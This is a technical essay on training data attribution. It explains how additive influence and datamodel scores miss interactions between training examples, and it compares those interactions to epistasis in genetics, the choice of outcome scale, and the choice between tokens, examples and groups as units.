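# Interactions between training examples and the limits of additive data attribution

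## What additive attribution assumes

Training data attribution estimates how parts of a model's training data affected the trained model's behaviour. The behaviour might be a language model's answer to one question, its accuracy on a benchmark, or a model's loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) on a single test image. The parts might be tokens, examples, documents or entire data sources. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses: choosing training data, tracing where a model picked up a fact, mounting or resisting attacks through the data, and paying the people who supplied it.

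Most attribution methods give each training example one score, and people estimate the effect of a group of examples by adding up their scores. The sum is correct only if each example contributes the same amount regardless of what else is in the training set, which training does not guarantee.

### The outcome function

The outcome function v(S) is the measured behaviour of a model trained on the subset S of the data. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary, so v(S) is better defined as an average over several runs.

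Attribution compares values of v. The leave-one-out effect of an item is the change in outcome after removing that item from the full training set and retraining. The group effect is the same comparison for a set of items removed or added together. The sign of an effect depends on the order of subtraction. The influence function estimates the change that removal causes, which is the outcome without the data minus the outcome with it. The table of two examples below uses the opposite order, so a positive effect there means that the data raised the outcome.

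There are too many subsets to train a model on each one. One experiment in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) had 24 removable groups of training data, which gives 2²⁴ subsets, or about 16.8 million possible training runs. The paper also describes how any outcome function v can be written as a constant plus a term for each item, each pair, each triple and so on, up to a term for all the items at once, with only one possible choice of coefficients. An additive attribution keeps the constant and the single-item terms and sets the rest to zero, which leaves 25 numbers for 24 groups.

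Assuming that scores add saves a lot of work and makes other problems easy too. For example, the most influential group of M examples is then the M examples with the highest scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes this shortcut and notes that it discards every interaction. *STRIDE* (2026) assumes that effects add and that only a few examples matter much, which makes it possible to recover individual scores from a modest number of measurements on subsets.

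### The influence function, in two steps

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, an old tool from robust statistics, to deep learning. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing training data without retraining the model.

Suppose training on N examples has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, in which each example has weight 1/N. If we add a small weight ε to every example in a group of k examples and minimise again, we get a model that depends on ε. Setting ε = 0 leaves the loss unchanged, while setting ε = −1/N removes the group's weight, which is the same as deleting the group. Deletion is therefore a step of fixed size along a path of reweighted models, and the influence function uses two linear approximations in place of that path.

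The reweighting shifts the parameters. Let g₁, …, gₖ be the loss gradients of the group's examples at θ (the directions in parameter space in which each example's loss rises fastest), and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how stiffly the loss resists movement in each direction. Following the tangent to the path at ε = 0 all the way to ε = −1/N gives the estimated new parameters θ′:

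θ′ − θ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

The shifted parameters then change the target, the quantity f(θ) that one wants to explain, such as the loss on a test example. Approximating f by its own tangent at θ means multiplying the shift by the gradient of f:

f(θ′) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹g₁ + (1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹g₂ + … + (1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹gₖ

If f is a loss, a positive total means that removing the group would make the model worse at the test example. Each term contains only one removed example, together with ∇f and H, which come from the model trained on all the data. Because both approximations stop at first order, the estimate for the group must be exactly the sum of the estimates for its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) state in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of the exact retraining effect.

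The gap appears in a very small learner whose training data is ten numbers, five 0s and five 2s. The "model" is the single number that minimises the average squared error, which is the mean of the data, 1. The target is also this mean.

- Removing one 0 moves the mean to 10/9, a change of 0.11. The influence estimate is 0.10, which is close.
- Removing all five 0s moves the mean to 2, a change of 1.00. The influence estimate is 0.50, and even the five exact leave-one-out effects sum to only 0.56.

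The target here is linear in the parameter, so the whole error comes from the parameter step, where each 0 removed moves the mean further than the last. A curved target causes the same kind of failure even when the parameter shifts add exactly. Suppose two removals each shift a parameter by 0.1 and together shift it by 0.2, and the target is the squared distance from the starting point. Each removal alone changes the target by 0.01, but the two together change it by 0.04. Keeping the next term in either expansion would introduce products of pairs of examples.

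In early experiments, additive scores did better than one might expect. For single removals, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining of a logistic regression on handwritten digits. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested harder cases, in which whole groups of examples were removed. Each of five datasets had 1,700 groups, many of them deliberately coherent, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ran from 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often badly off and mostly too small, as in the ten-number example. The models were all logistic regressions or their multi-class equivalent, with a convex loss. Koh, Ang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the pattern breaks down, so the good rankings seem to reflect something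 about real datasets that their theory did not explain.

### Other routes to a sum

A linear datamodel involves no gradients at all. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train many models on random subsets of the data, record the outcome of each, and fit a regression that predicts the outcome from which examples were present:

predicted v(S) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if example i is in S and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is the example's score. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set and fitted 50,000 weights for each target image, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. On new random subsets, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was above 0.99.

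The correlation on random subsets is striking for a model with no interaction terms, but it is little evidence about how any particular pair of examples interacts. A random half of a large dataset nearly always contains about half of any cluster of similar images, so each weight is an average effect under that condition. Random halves almost never show what happens when the entire cluster is missing. Ilyas and colleagues also removed training images chosen by weight. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images was enough to make models get the answer wrong, so the weights do carry causal information.

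*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn. For each training step that used an example, TracIn multiplies the step size by the dot product of that example's gradient and the test example's gradient, then sums the results over the run. *TRAK* (2023) treats the model's output as linear in its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection and averages over several trained models. Both methods give each example one score, to be added to the scores of other examples.

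In TracIn's idealised form, with one example per step, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss during training. That equality holds only for the run that took place. Deleting ten examples would not necessarily raise the final test loss by the sum of their ten scores, because every step after the first deleted example would start from different parameters.

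Heidari and colleagues state as a proposition that if a predictor estimates the outcome for a subset by summing fixed scores for its members, it has no interaction terms, and each item contributes the same amount in every context. This holds however the scores were calculated. Recomputing the scores after each change to the data would avoid this limitation, but would lose the convenience of a single list.

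### Two examples, three kinds of score

A list of scores leaves out interactions between training examples, and two examples are enough to show this. Let v be the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly.

Two items are redundant if they can substitute for each other, so that their combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects, and complementary if their combined effect is more than that sum. Heidari and colleagues built a task that contains both. A small transformer has to chain three additions, such as 2 + 4 = 6, 6 + 7 = 13 and 13 + 3 = 16, and it learns the individual additions from separate groups of training data. Two groups that teach "+4" are redundant. A group that teaches "+4" and one that teaches "+7" are complementary, because the chain fails if either is missing.

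In the table, the redundant pair reaches 0.6 with either example alone, while the complementary pair reaches it only with both. The last column shows a pair whose effects are additive.

| | Redundant | Complementary | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅), neither example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v(A) and v(B), one example | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| v(AB), both examples | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Leave-one-out effect, each | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
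| Effect of adding it alone, each | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value, each | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Interaction, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

The leave-one-out effect of A is v(AB) − v(B), its effect when B is present. The effect of adding A alone is v(A) − v(∅). The interaction is the difference between these two effects, and it measures how much B's presence changes A's effect. With more than two items, there are other ways to define such a coefficient.

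The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an item's contribution over all the orders in which the items could arrive. In the redundant case, with two examples and so two orders, A contributes 0.6 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, an average of 0.3. In the complementary case, it contributes nothing if it arrives first and 0.6 if it arrives second, which also averages 0.3. As Deng and colleagues explain, Shapley values must add up to the value of the whole dataset, and items that contribute equally must receive equal scores. Any two interchangeable examples worth 0.6 together therefore get 0.3 each, regardless of how they interact.

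A linear datamodel fitted by least squares to all four outcomes does no better, giving A and B a weight of 0.3 each in all three columns. For both the redundant and the complementary pair, its predictions are off by 0.15 on all four outcomes. The errors for one pair have the opposite signs to those for the other, and only this difference distinguishes the two pairs.

Leave-one-out effects do differ between the columns, but a single effect can be interpreted in more than one way. An example can score zero because it is redundant or because it is useless. Deleting every example that scores zero would remove both A and B from the redundant pair and reduce the outcome from 0.6 to 0. Summing the effects also gives the wrong total, 0 for the redundant pair and 1.2 for the complementary pair, when removing both examples lowers the outcome by 0.6 in either case.

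Heidari and colleagues relate the scores through a plot of A's expected contribution against t, the probability that each other item is present. As t increases, the line falls from 0.6 to 0 for the redundant pair, rises from 0 to 0.6 for the complementary pair, and stays at 0.3 for the additive pair. The leave-one-out effect is the line's height at t = 1, and the Shapley value is its average height. With two items, the interaction is the slope, which cannot be determined from a single height or average.

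Real datasets contain many near-copies, so the redundant column is a common case. Garima and colleagues argue against leave-one-out effects because deleting one of several copies will probably change nothing, even if the copies matter a great deal together. In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) describe how influence functions spread credit evenly over redundant examples, so a hundred examples that all teach one essential fact can each rank below a single example that teaches something minor but unique. They also describe how idealised TracIn tends to give the credit to whichever copy came up first in training. In both cases, the ranking depends more on the number of copies or when they appeared than on how important their content was for training the model.

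### The parallel with genetics

Geneticists face the same problem in epistasis, where the effect of one genetic variant depends on which other variants are present. A variant corresponds to a training item, a genotype (the set of variants an organism carries) to a training set, and a phenotype (the observed trait) to the behaviour of the trained model. In *Considerations in the search for epistasis*, Balvert, Cooper-Knock and colleagues (2024) write a trait as a constant, plus a term for each variant, plus terms for products of variants. The full expansion of v(S) has the same form.

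A meta-analysis of twin studies found that the data for 69% of traits were consistent with a purely additive model. In their review, Balvert and colleagues caution that such data do not demonstrate additivity and that interactions may still be present. The same caution applies to a linear datamodel with a correlation of 0.99.

The other lesson from genetics is that an additive model may fall short for reasons other than interactions. For many traits, the combined effects of known variants account for less of the inheritance than twin studies imply. Epistasis, or interaction between genes, has long been a candidate explanation, but searches for it have so far mostly failed to close the gap. One rival explanation is that studies may be too small to detect all the weak additive effects. An additive data attribution that predicts poorly might likewise have noisy estimates rather than missing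 interactions.

The parallel fails in two ways, and the first favors attribution. Human geneticists mostly work with the genotypes that people happen to have. Variants occur together because of shared ancestry, and many combinations are too rare to study. Someone who trains models can choose any subset of the data, randomly include or exclude each example, and retrain on the same set to measure how much the result varies. The nearest equivalent in biology is the large yeast screen, in which researchers knock out chosen combinations of genes. Balvert and colleagues cite such screens as good observational evidence for epistasis. The obstacle in machine learning is the price of each training run.

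The second difference, which makes attribution harder, is that an organism carries all its variants from the start, whereas a model is trained on its data in sequence. The same examples in a different order can produce a different model. Writing the outcome as v(S), a function of a set, leaves out the effect of order.

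## Choosing the reference set and the outcome scale

The interaction between two training items, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅), depends on which of the thousands of other items in a real dataset are present, and on whether v is a probability, a loss or something else. It therefore has a definite value only once both the reference set and the outcome scale are fixed. Changing either one can change the interaction's sign as well as its size.

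### One pair, several backgrounds

Take a version of the chained-addition task of Heidari and colleagues with four removable groups of data. Groups A and B each teach "+4", C teaches "+7" and D teaches "+3". Let v be 1 if the trained model can carry out all three additions in a row and 0 otherwise. The model succeeds only if its training set contains C, D and at least one of A and B.

Call the rest of the training data the background, T. The interaction between A and B in that background is the double difference

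v(T+A+B) − v(T+A) − v(T+B) + v(T)

If T lacks C or D, the model fails with or without A and B, so all four terms of the double difference are 0 and there is no interaction. If T contains both C and D, the double difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is complete redundancy.

Averages over backgrounds fall in between. If each of the other groups is present independently with probability t, the expected interaction between A and B is −t², because C and D must both be present. For C and D it is 1 − (1 − t)², the chance that at least one "+4" group is present. For A and C it is t(1 − t), because they interact only when D is present and B is absent.

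| Background | A and B | C and D | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set (t = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the other data (t = 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal weight for every background (t = ½) | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Equal weight for every background size (average over t) | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

In cooperative game theory, the two averages are known as the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices. The Banzhaf index gives every background the same weight. In a large dataset nearly all backgrounds contain about half of the items, so the index measures how a pair interacts in a random half of the data. The Shapley index gives every background size, from empty to nearly the whole dataset, the same total weight, split equally among the backgrounds of that size. It suits someone who wants to divide credit without favouring any dataset size.

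The row with all the other data present is the relevant one for deciding whether to delete A and B from a finished dataset. The empty-set row applies when someone is adding data to almost nothing. In fine-tuning, "nothing" means the model before fine-tuning, which may already have learned a good deal. Checking only these two rows can miss an interaction. Groups A and C interact in only one of the four backgrounds, which is neither the empty one nor the full one.

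### Two ways to write the outcome function

The expansion of v(S) into a constant, single-item terms, pair terms and so on usually codes an item's presence as 1 and its absence as 0. This is the multilinear expansion. For the four groups it is

v = z_A z_C z_D + z_B z_C z_D − z_A z_B z_C z_D

Each coefficient measures an effect relative to the empty set. The coefficient of a pair is its double difference at the empty set, and the coefficient of a triple is the change in a pair's interaction when the third item is added. Here all the single-item and pair coefficients are zero, so a search that added only one or two groups to an empty training set would find no effect. The interaction degree, the largest number of items in any nonzero term, is four.

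The Walsh expansion, a kind of Fourier expansion, codes presence as +1 and absence as −1. For two items it is v = w₀ + w_A x_A + w_B x_B + w_AB x_A x_B, which gives four equations:

- v(AB) = w₀ + w_A + w_B + w_AB
- v(A) = w₀ + w_A − w_B − w_AB
- v(B) = w₀ − w_A + w_B − w_AB
- v(∅) = w₀ − w_A − w_B + w_AB

The double difference v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) equals 4w_AB because all the other terms cancel, so the Walsh coefficient w_AB is a quarter of the double difference. The redundant pair with an interaction of −0.6 has a Walsh coefficient of −0.15, which is why the best additive fit missed each of its four outcomes by 0.15. With more than two items, w_AB is a quarter of the Banzhaf index, which is the double difference averaged with equal weight over all backgrounds.

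Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) applied a more general form of this expansion in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, using training sets that include each example with probability p. They proved that each weight in the best-fitting linear datamodel equals that example's average effect over such training sets. Datamodels fitted at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 therefore estimate different quantities, no matter how many models one trains. They expect real networks to change little when p changes modestly, but their mathematical results do not guarantee it. Ilyas and colleagues trained on random subsets containing 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of the data and found that the most useful fraction depended on the application.

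Neither expansion is more correct. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, give a minimal example in which the outcome is 1 when both items are present and 0 otherwise. If absence and presence are coded as 0 and 1, there are no single-item effects and the interaction is 1. Coding them as −1 and 1 instead gives a constant, two single-item effects and an interaction, each equal to ¼. The interaction degree is two under both codings. The coding therefore changes the strength of a particular interaction but not whether effects add in every background.

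### Bateson's masking and Fisher's deviation

Geneticists have used the word epistasis in two senses since the early twentieth century. William Bateson used it to mean that one gene masks another, as when a gene that blocks pigment hides the effect of a colour gene. Ronald Fisher used "epistacy" more broadly, as a statistical term for any deviation from an additive fit to a population.

Masking is a property of particular genotypes, whereas Fisher's deviation also depends on how common each variant is. In the redundant pair, each item completely masks the other, however often the two appear in training sets. But if training sets include each item independently with probability 0.1, the interaction accounts for only 5% of the variance in the outcome. That share rises to 33% at a probability of 0.5 and 82% at 0.9.

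### How much high-order interaction is real

Modern studies of mutations are split the same way. Biochemists usually measure a mutation's effect relative to one reference sequence, the wild type, while others average the effect over genetic backgrounds. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) showed that both approaches, as well as regression, are weighted versions of a single mathematical transform.

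One of their examples is a protein that binds a small partner molecule. Two mutations in the protein and one in the partner make eight combinations, and the outcome is the binding energy in kcal/mol, where lower means tighter. The partner's mutation raises the energy by 2.22 when the protein is wild type, but lowers it by 1.54 when the protein has one of its two mutations. Averaged over all four versions of the protein, the effect is −0.41, so a mutation that weakens binding to the wild-type protein is close to neutral on average. The interaction between the partner's mutation and that protein mutation is −3.76 when the other protein mutation is absent, and −2.92 when averaged over its absence and presence.

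Their other example, four mutations in a potassium channel, seems to be dominated by high-order interaction. When measured from the wild type, the average size of the terms rises from 6.9 for single mutations to 19.1 for all four. Averaging over backgrounds reduces the average size of the single, pair and triple terms to less than 2, but leaves the four-way term at 19.1 because there are no other mutations to average over. Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the four sites act as a unit.

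Part of that contrast comes from the scaling convention that Poelwijk and colleagues use. They report the whole averaged double difference for a pair, which is 4 times the Walsh coefficient, and for a four-way term the factor is 16. The squared Walsh coefficients, excluding the constant, add up to the variance of the outcomes. In the channel data, the four-way term accounts for 19% of that variance and the single mutations for 52%. The four-way interaction is real and substantial, but its raw value, twelve times that of a typical single effect, overstates its importance.

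Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) reanalysed 20 datasets with between 32 and 160,000 possible variants in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*. When they averaged effects over backgrounds and allowed for the instruments' measurement limits, single effects and pairwise interactions explained a median of 96% of the variance in held-out variants, and never less than 92%. Adding three-way terms raised the median by about 2 percentage points. When they instead computed each term by subtraction from the wild type, the models explained a median of less than 20% of the variance among variants with more mutations.

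Noise explains some of this difference. Computing a k-way term by subtraction combines 2ᵏ measurements, so if their errors are independent and equal in size on average, the term's error is typically 2^(k/2) times that of one measurement. The factor is 2 for a pair and 4 for four items. Computing a training-data interaction from single runs accumulates seed noise in the same way, but averaging over many backgrounds cancels much of it.

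Dupic and colleagues, who had produced several of the datasets, objected that most of the original studies had used regression rather than subtraction. For variants with two states per site, regression gives the same predictions under any coding. They also argued that interactions can be large without explaining much variance. In one of their antibody datasets, some five-way coefficients reached 0.5, with an estimated error of about 0.005. Park and colleagues replied in *Response to “Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple”* that regression inflates such individual coefficients.

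The two groups agree that high-order terms add little to predictions across all variants, but disagree about whether individual coefficients are meaningful. For training data, whether these terms matter depends on the task. Someone predicting outcomes for random subsets can probably ignore terms that explain 2% of the variance, but someone deleting a specific set of documents can't, because that deletion may be one of the few cases where such a term is large.

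### An additive quantity behind a curve

The scale of the outcome can create interactions even when the underlying effects add. Suppose a model's log-odds of giving a certain answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), are −4 without items A and B, and each item adds 2.

| | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither item | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| One item | −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| Both items | 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
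| Interaction | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |

The items are additive in log-odds, complementary in probability and redundant in log-probability, which is the usual language-model loss with its sign reversed. The interaction in probability also depends on the starting log-odds. It is −0.28 if they start at 0 instead of −4, and zero if they start at −2. This is because the curve from log-odds to probability is S-shaped and steepest at a probability of 0.5, so the same increase of 2 in log-odds raises the probability more in the middle of the curve than at either end.

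Geneticists call this global epistasis. Mutations have additive effects on a hidden quantity, and the measured trait is a nonlinear function of that quantity. Every pair of mutations then seems to interact, although this one function causes all the apparent interactions.

*Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (Sailer and Harms, 2017) simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed their total through a gently saturating curve. A standard analysis then found spurious interactions among as many as four mutations. Sailer and Harms proposed plotting each observed outcome against the sum of the average single effects. In this plot, a hidden curve bends the overall trend, while specific interactions scatter points around it. In another simulation, which contained both a curve and real interactions, they fitted and removed the curve before estimating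 the interactions. The squared correlation between the estimated and true coefficients was 0.93, compared with 0.24 when they ignored the curve.

They then applied the method to seven real datasets, chosen because earlier work had reported high-order interactions in them. Five had a nonlinear scale. After correction, interactions among three or more mutations still accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation, with an average of 12.7%, so the nonlinear scale did not fully explain the interactions in these datasets.

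Park and colleagues found that scale mattered more. Adding an S-shaped curve with upper and lower limits raised the median variance explained by single effects alone from 59% to 92%. The curve helped most in datasets where many variants were at a measurement limit. In the most extreme dataset, where 99.9% of variants were at the lower limit, the share explained by single effects rose from 1% to 97%. A benchmark has the same problem if most retrained models score close to 0% or 100% on it.

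A fitted curve can also hide real interactions. Dupic and colleagues simulated additive effects plus four pairwise interactions, with no hidden curve, and the plot of observed against predicted outcomes still bent. Fitting a curve to that bend would have erased part of the real interactions. Park and colleagues found in their own simulations that the curve did not absorb specific interactions when they estimated both together. The results are compatible because the problem comes from fitting the curve to a purely additive model first. *MoCHI*, a neural-network tool for mutation data, also estimates the curve and the interactions together.

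### Why datamodels use margins

Ilyas and colleagues recorded each retrained model's margin on the target image, which is the score (logit) of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They decided against recording only whether the model classified the image correctly, because that discards the model's confidence and because least-squares regression handles yes-or-no outcomes badly. TRAK uses the log-odds of the correct answer. These suit its linear treatment of the network because log-odds, unlike probabilities, are linear in the parameters of a logistic regression.

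Saunshi and colleagues suggest a further reason. Suppose a model classifies a test image correctly if its training set contains at least 11 of 20 closely related images, and each of the 20 is present with probability 0.9. The presence of any single image changes the result only about three times in 100,000, but removing ten of them makes the model fail every time. The group effect is more than 3,000 times the sum of the ten single effects. If a steep logistic curve replaces the sharp threshold, the log-odds are linear in the number of related images present, so the single effects add up exactly on that scale. This shows that a margin can remove very large interactions, but it does so here only because the example has an additive quantity built into it, and experiments are needed to find out whether a real network has one.

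Converting between scales takes little extra compute, since the same retrained models supply probabilities, log-odds and losses. When results are averaged over seeds, however, it matters whether one averages before or after converting. If two runs give log-odds of −6 and +2, their average is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.44. An attribution should also be reported on the scale that people care about. If effects add in log-odds and people care about how often a model produces a harmful answer, one can add the scores and then convert the total to a probability, whereas adding the separate changes in probability would give the wrong result.

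### What rescaling cannot remove

If A and B each raise the outcome alone, and together raise it further than either does alone, there is always an increasing curve that rescales the outcome so that their effects add. Finding such a curve for one pair is therefore very weak evidence that the items act independently. The evidence is stronger when the same curve works for many pairs, including pairs that weren't used to choose it.

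Changing the outcome scale cannot remove the interaction between completely redundant examples. If A and B are such a pair, adding A to the empty set changes the outcome but adding it to B does not, whatever the scale. However, two models may appear tied only because the measurement has a ceiling. For example, both can answer every benchmark question correctly and still have quite different log-odds.

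No increasing curve can remove an interaction that reverses the sign of an effect, either. Suppose that adding examples in one output format (A) raises the share of valid answers from 0.2 to 0.6, and that adding examples in an incompatible format (B) does the same, but that a model trained on both mixes the formats and its share is only 0.4. Adding A then helps when B is absent and hurts when B is present. An increasing curve g preserves order, so g(0.6) − g(0.2) is positive and g(0.4) − g(0.6) is negative. The interaction is the second difference minus the first, so it is negative for every such g. The binding mutation whose effect changes from +2.22 to −1.54 is a measured case, and both effects are many times larger than their errors.

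A reversal can occur even when two items, A and B, do not act on each other directly. If the outcome is best at some intermediate value of a hidden quantity, two items that each raise the quantity can help separately but overshoot together, even though their effects on the quantity add. One can distinguish this from a specific conflict between A and B by testing other items that raise the same quantity. If overshoot is the explanation, they should reverse A's effect too.

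## Choosing the unit: tokens, examples or groups

Experiments can only detect interactions between separate units. The outcome function v(S) treats the training data as a list of items to include or leave out. These items can be tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), documents, or larger groups such as all the pages from one website. If two copies of a page form one unit, no experiment on those units will show that the copies are redundant. If every token is a unit, there are far too many combinations to test, and it is unclear what leaving one out means.

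### Why token scores add up

A language model trains on a document by predicting each token from the tokens before it. If ℓₜ is the loss on token t, the loss on a document of T tokens is ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the influence estimate for removing the document splits in the same way:

(1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹g = (1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ₁ + … + (1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_T

Each term on the right is one token's score. The scores add up to the document's score by construction, so the match is not evidence that tokens act independently. It also doesn't show that the right tokens got the credit, because the total can be split among the tokens in more than one way.

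Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scored training text for models with up to 52 billion parameters and mostly split the scores differently, by the position where the weights are applied. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so their gradient is also a sum over positions. The term for one position depends on earlier tokens, through the network's activations, and on the losses of later tokens. If a passage containing "President George Washington" matters because the model learns to predict "George", this method highlights "President", where the update happens. Grosse and colleagues warn that a high-scoring token may not be the one whose removal would matter most, for example if the network gathers information at punctuation marks.

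### Masking a token or deleting it

A token is both a target that the model learns to predict and context for every later prediction in the document. Masking the token's loss means the model is no longer trained to predict it but still uses it as context. Deleting the token from the text removes it from both roles. The formula above estimates the effect of masking.

Suppose that training on the sentence "Mali's capital is Bamako", with one token per word, raises a model's log-odds of naming Bamako as Mali's capital by 2, and that the whole increase comes from learning to predict "Bamako" from the full context.

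| Change to the sentence | Training signal for "Bamako" | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the loss on "Mali's", "capital" or both | Predict it after "Mali's capital is" | 0 |
| Mask the loss on "Bamako" | None | 2 |
| Delete "Mali's" | Predict it after "capital is" | 2 |
| Delete "capital" | Predict it after "Mali's is" | 2 |
| Delete both | Predict it after "is" | 2 |

Masking gives all the credit to "Bamako" and scores "Mali's" and "capital" at zero, which hides an interaction between those two words. They are complementary, since deleting either one is as bad as deleting both.

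The general formula shows what is missing. Let ℓ′ₛ be the loss on a later token s once token t has gone from its context. The influence estimate for deleting token t is then

(1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹ [∇ℓₜ + the sum over later tokens s of (∇ℓₛ − ∇ℓ′ₛ)]

Masking scores include only ∇ℓₜ, the gradient of the loss on token t, whereas deleting a token also changes the context for later tokens and therefore their gradients. If two tokens are deleted, the later gradients depend on a context that lacks both, so the separate estimates need not add up to the estimate for deleting both. Token deletions can therefore interact even under the linear approximations that make influence scores for whole examples additive. The real effects of masking can also interact. If a document states the same fact twice, masking either statement may have little effect, while masking both removes the fact.

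Grosse and colleagues derived separate scores for a token's roles as target and as context. The target score comes from reducing the token's weight in the loss. The context score comes from shrinking the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network, although they were not satisfied with this definition. They tried both scores on the passage that most influenced a 52-billion-parameter model's answer about what water is made of. The context score was highest for "water" and the target score was highest for "hydrogen".

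Editing text is different again, because it replaces the content. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compared reweighting influential fine-tuning examples with rewriting them in four language models, and measured how often each model declined to answer when it should. Reweighting did not reliably have the effect that the influence scores predicted, at any strength tried. Some examples that were of little use for reweighting were effective targets for rewriting.

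### Computing and checking token scores

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling. Noisy training steps produce many slightly different copies of the model, and an item's influence on a query is the negative covariance between their losses across those copies. For Pythia-2.8B, this gave a score for every pairing of a training token with a query token. The most strongly correlated pairs included translations, such as "she" and "elle", and different spellings, such as "3" and "three". The method captures higher-order effects of the parameters, but the covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the score for a group of tokens is still the sum of their individual scores.

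Kreer and colleagues checked their method against retraining, but they left out whole examples. On CIFAR-10, the method did about as well as EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation Grosse and colleagues used, but it did worse on a small language model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores a training token by how much its log-likelihood differs between two updated versions of the model. The paper illustrates these scores with highlighted passages.

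Adding or averaging over a whole document can obscure the tokens that matter. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, each stated in N differently worded documents. For each fact, they measured the share of its N documents that ranked in the top N by attribution score. As N rose from 1 to 50, this recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

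The loss causes part of the problem. For a token that the model predicts with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds. A token that the model has learned to predict confidently therefore scores close to zero, even if it states the fact in question. In one setting with N = 50, Yu and colleagues found that a simple gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only each document's ten highest token scores raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds gradients raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

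A top-ten average is a good way to find documents, but it does not estimate the effect of removing one, because it ignores most of the text. Yu and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing benchmark and retrained. Log-odds gradients increased the resulting fall in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, log-odds gradients and the top-ten average together increased it from 30% to 46%. With log-odds gradients, restricting the score to ten tokens changed the fall by at most six points in either direction. They removed documents rather than tokens, so this does not test the token scores themselves.

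Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to reduce toxicity by acting first on whole training examples and then on tokens. They ranked examples by their influence on toxic output and retrained a 160-million-parameter model without the top ones, but removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. They then scored each token by its influence on toxic output minus its influence on harmless text, and selected high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 2% of all tokens. For a 410-million-parameter model, masking the loss on these tokens cut the toxicity score from 0.57 to 0.30, and training the model to avoid predicting them cut it to 0.14.

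These results show that token scores can identify a useful set of tokens to suppress. They are weaker evidence that the choice of unit explains them, since the scoring formula also changed. Including neighbouring tokens also affected the results in a way that individual scores would not predict. The toxicity score was 0.44 without neighbours. It was 0.48 with two neighbours on each side instead of one, perhaps because the selection then included too much harmless text. None of the studies described here, including that of Coalson and colleagues, compared predicted effect sizes for tokens or sets of tokens with the results of retraining.

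The best evidence that masking and removal differ comes from work that used no influence scores. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web text, using a classifier to find medical tokens. In one version they masked the loss on those tokens, and in another they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder so that the model never saw them. Filtering tokens did less damage to related biology knowledge than filtering documents, for the same reduction in medical ability. At the largest scale, a model trained on unfiltered data could match the placeholder model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

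Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the largest models on medical text to see how quickly they recovered. The placeholder model needed roughly four times as much text as the masked model to match an unfiltered one. After training to refuse medical questions, the placeholder model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the masked model refused slightly less often. A model with masked losses still receives medical words as context and can learn something about them.

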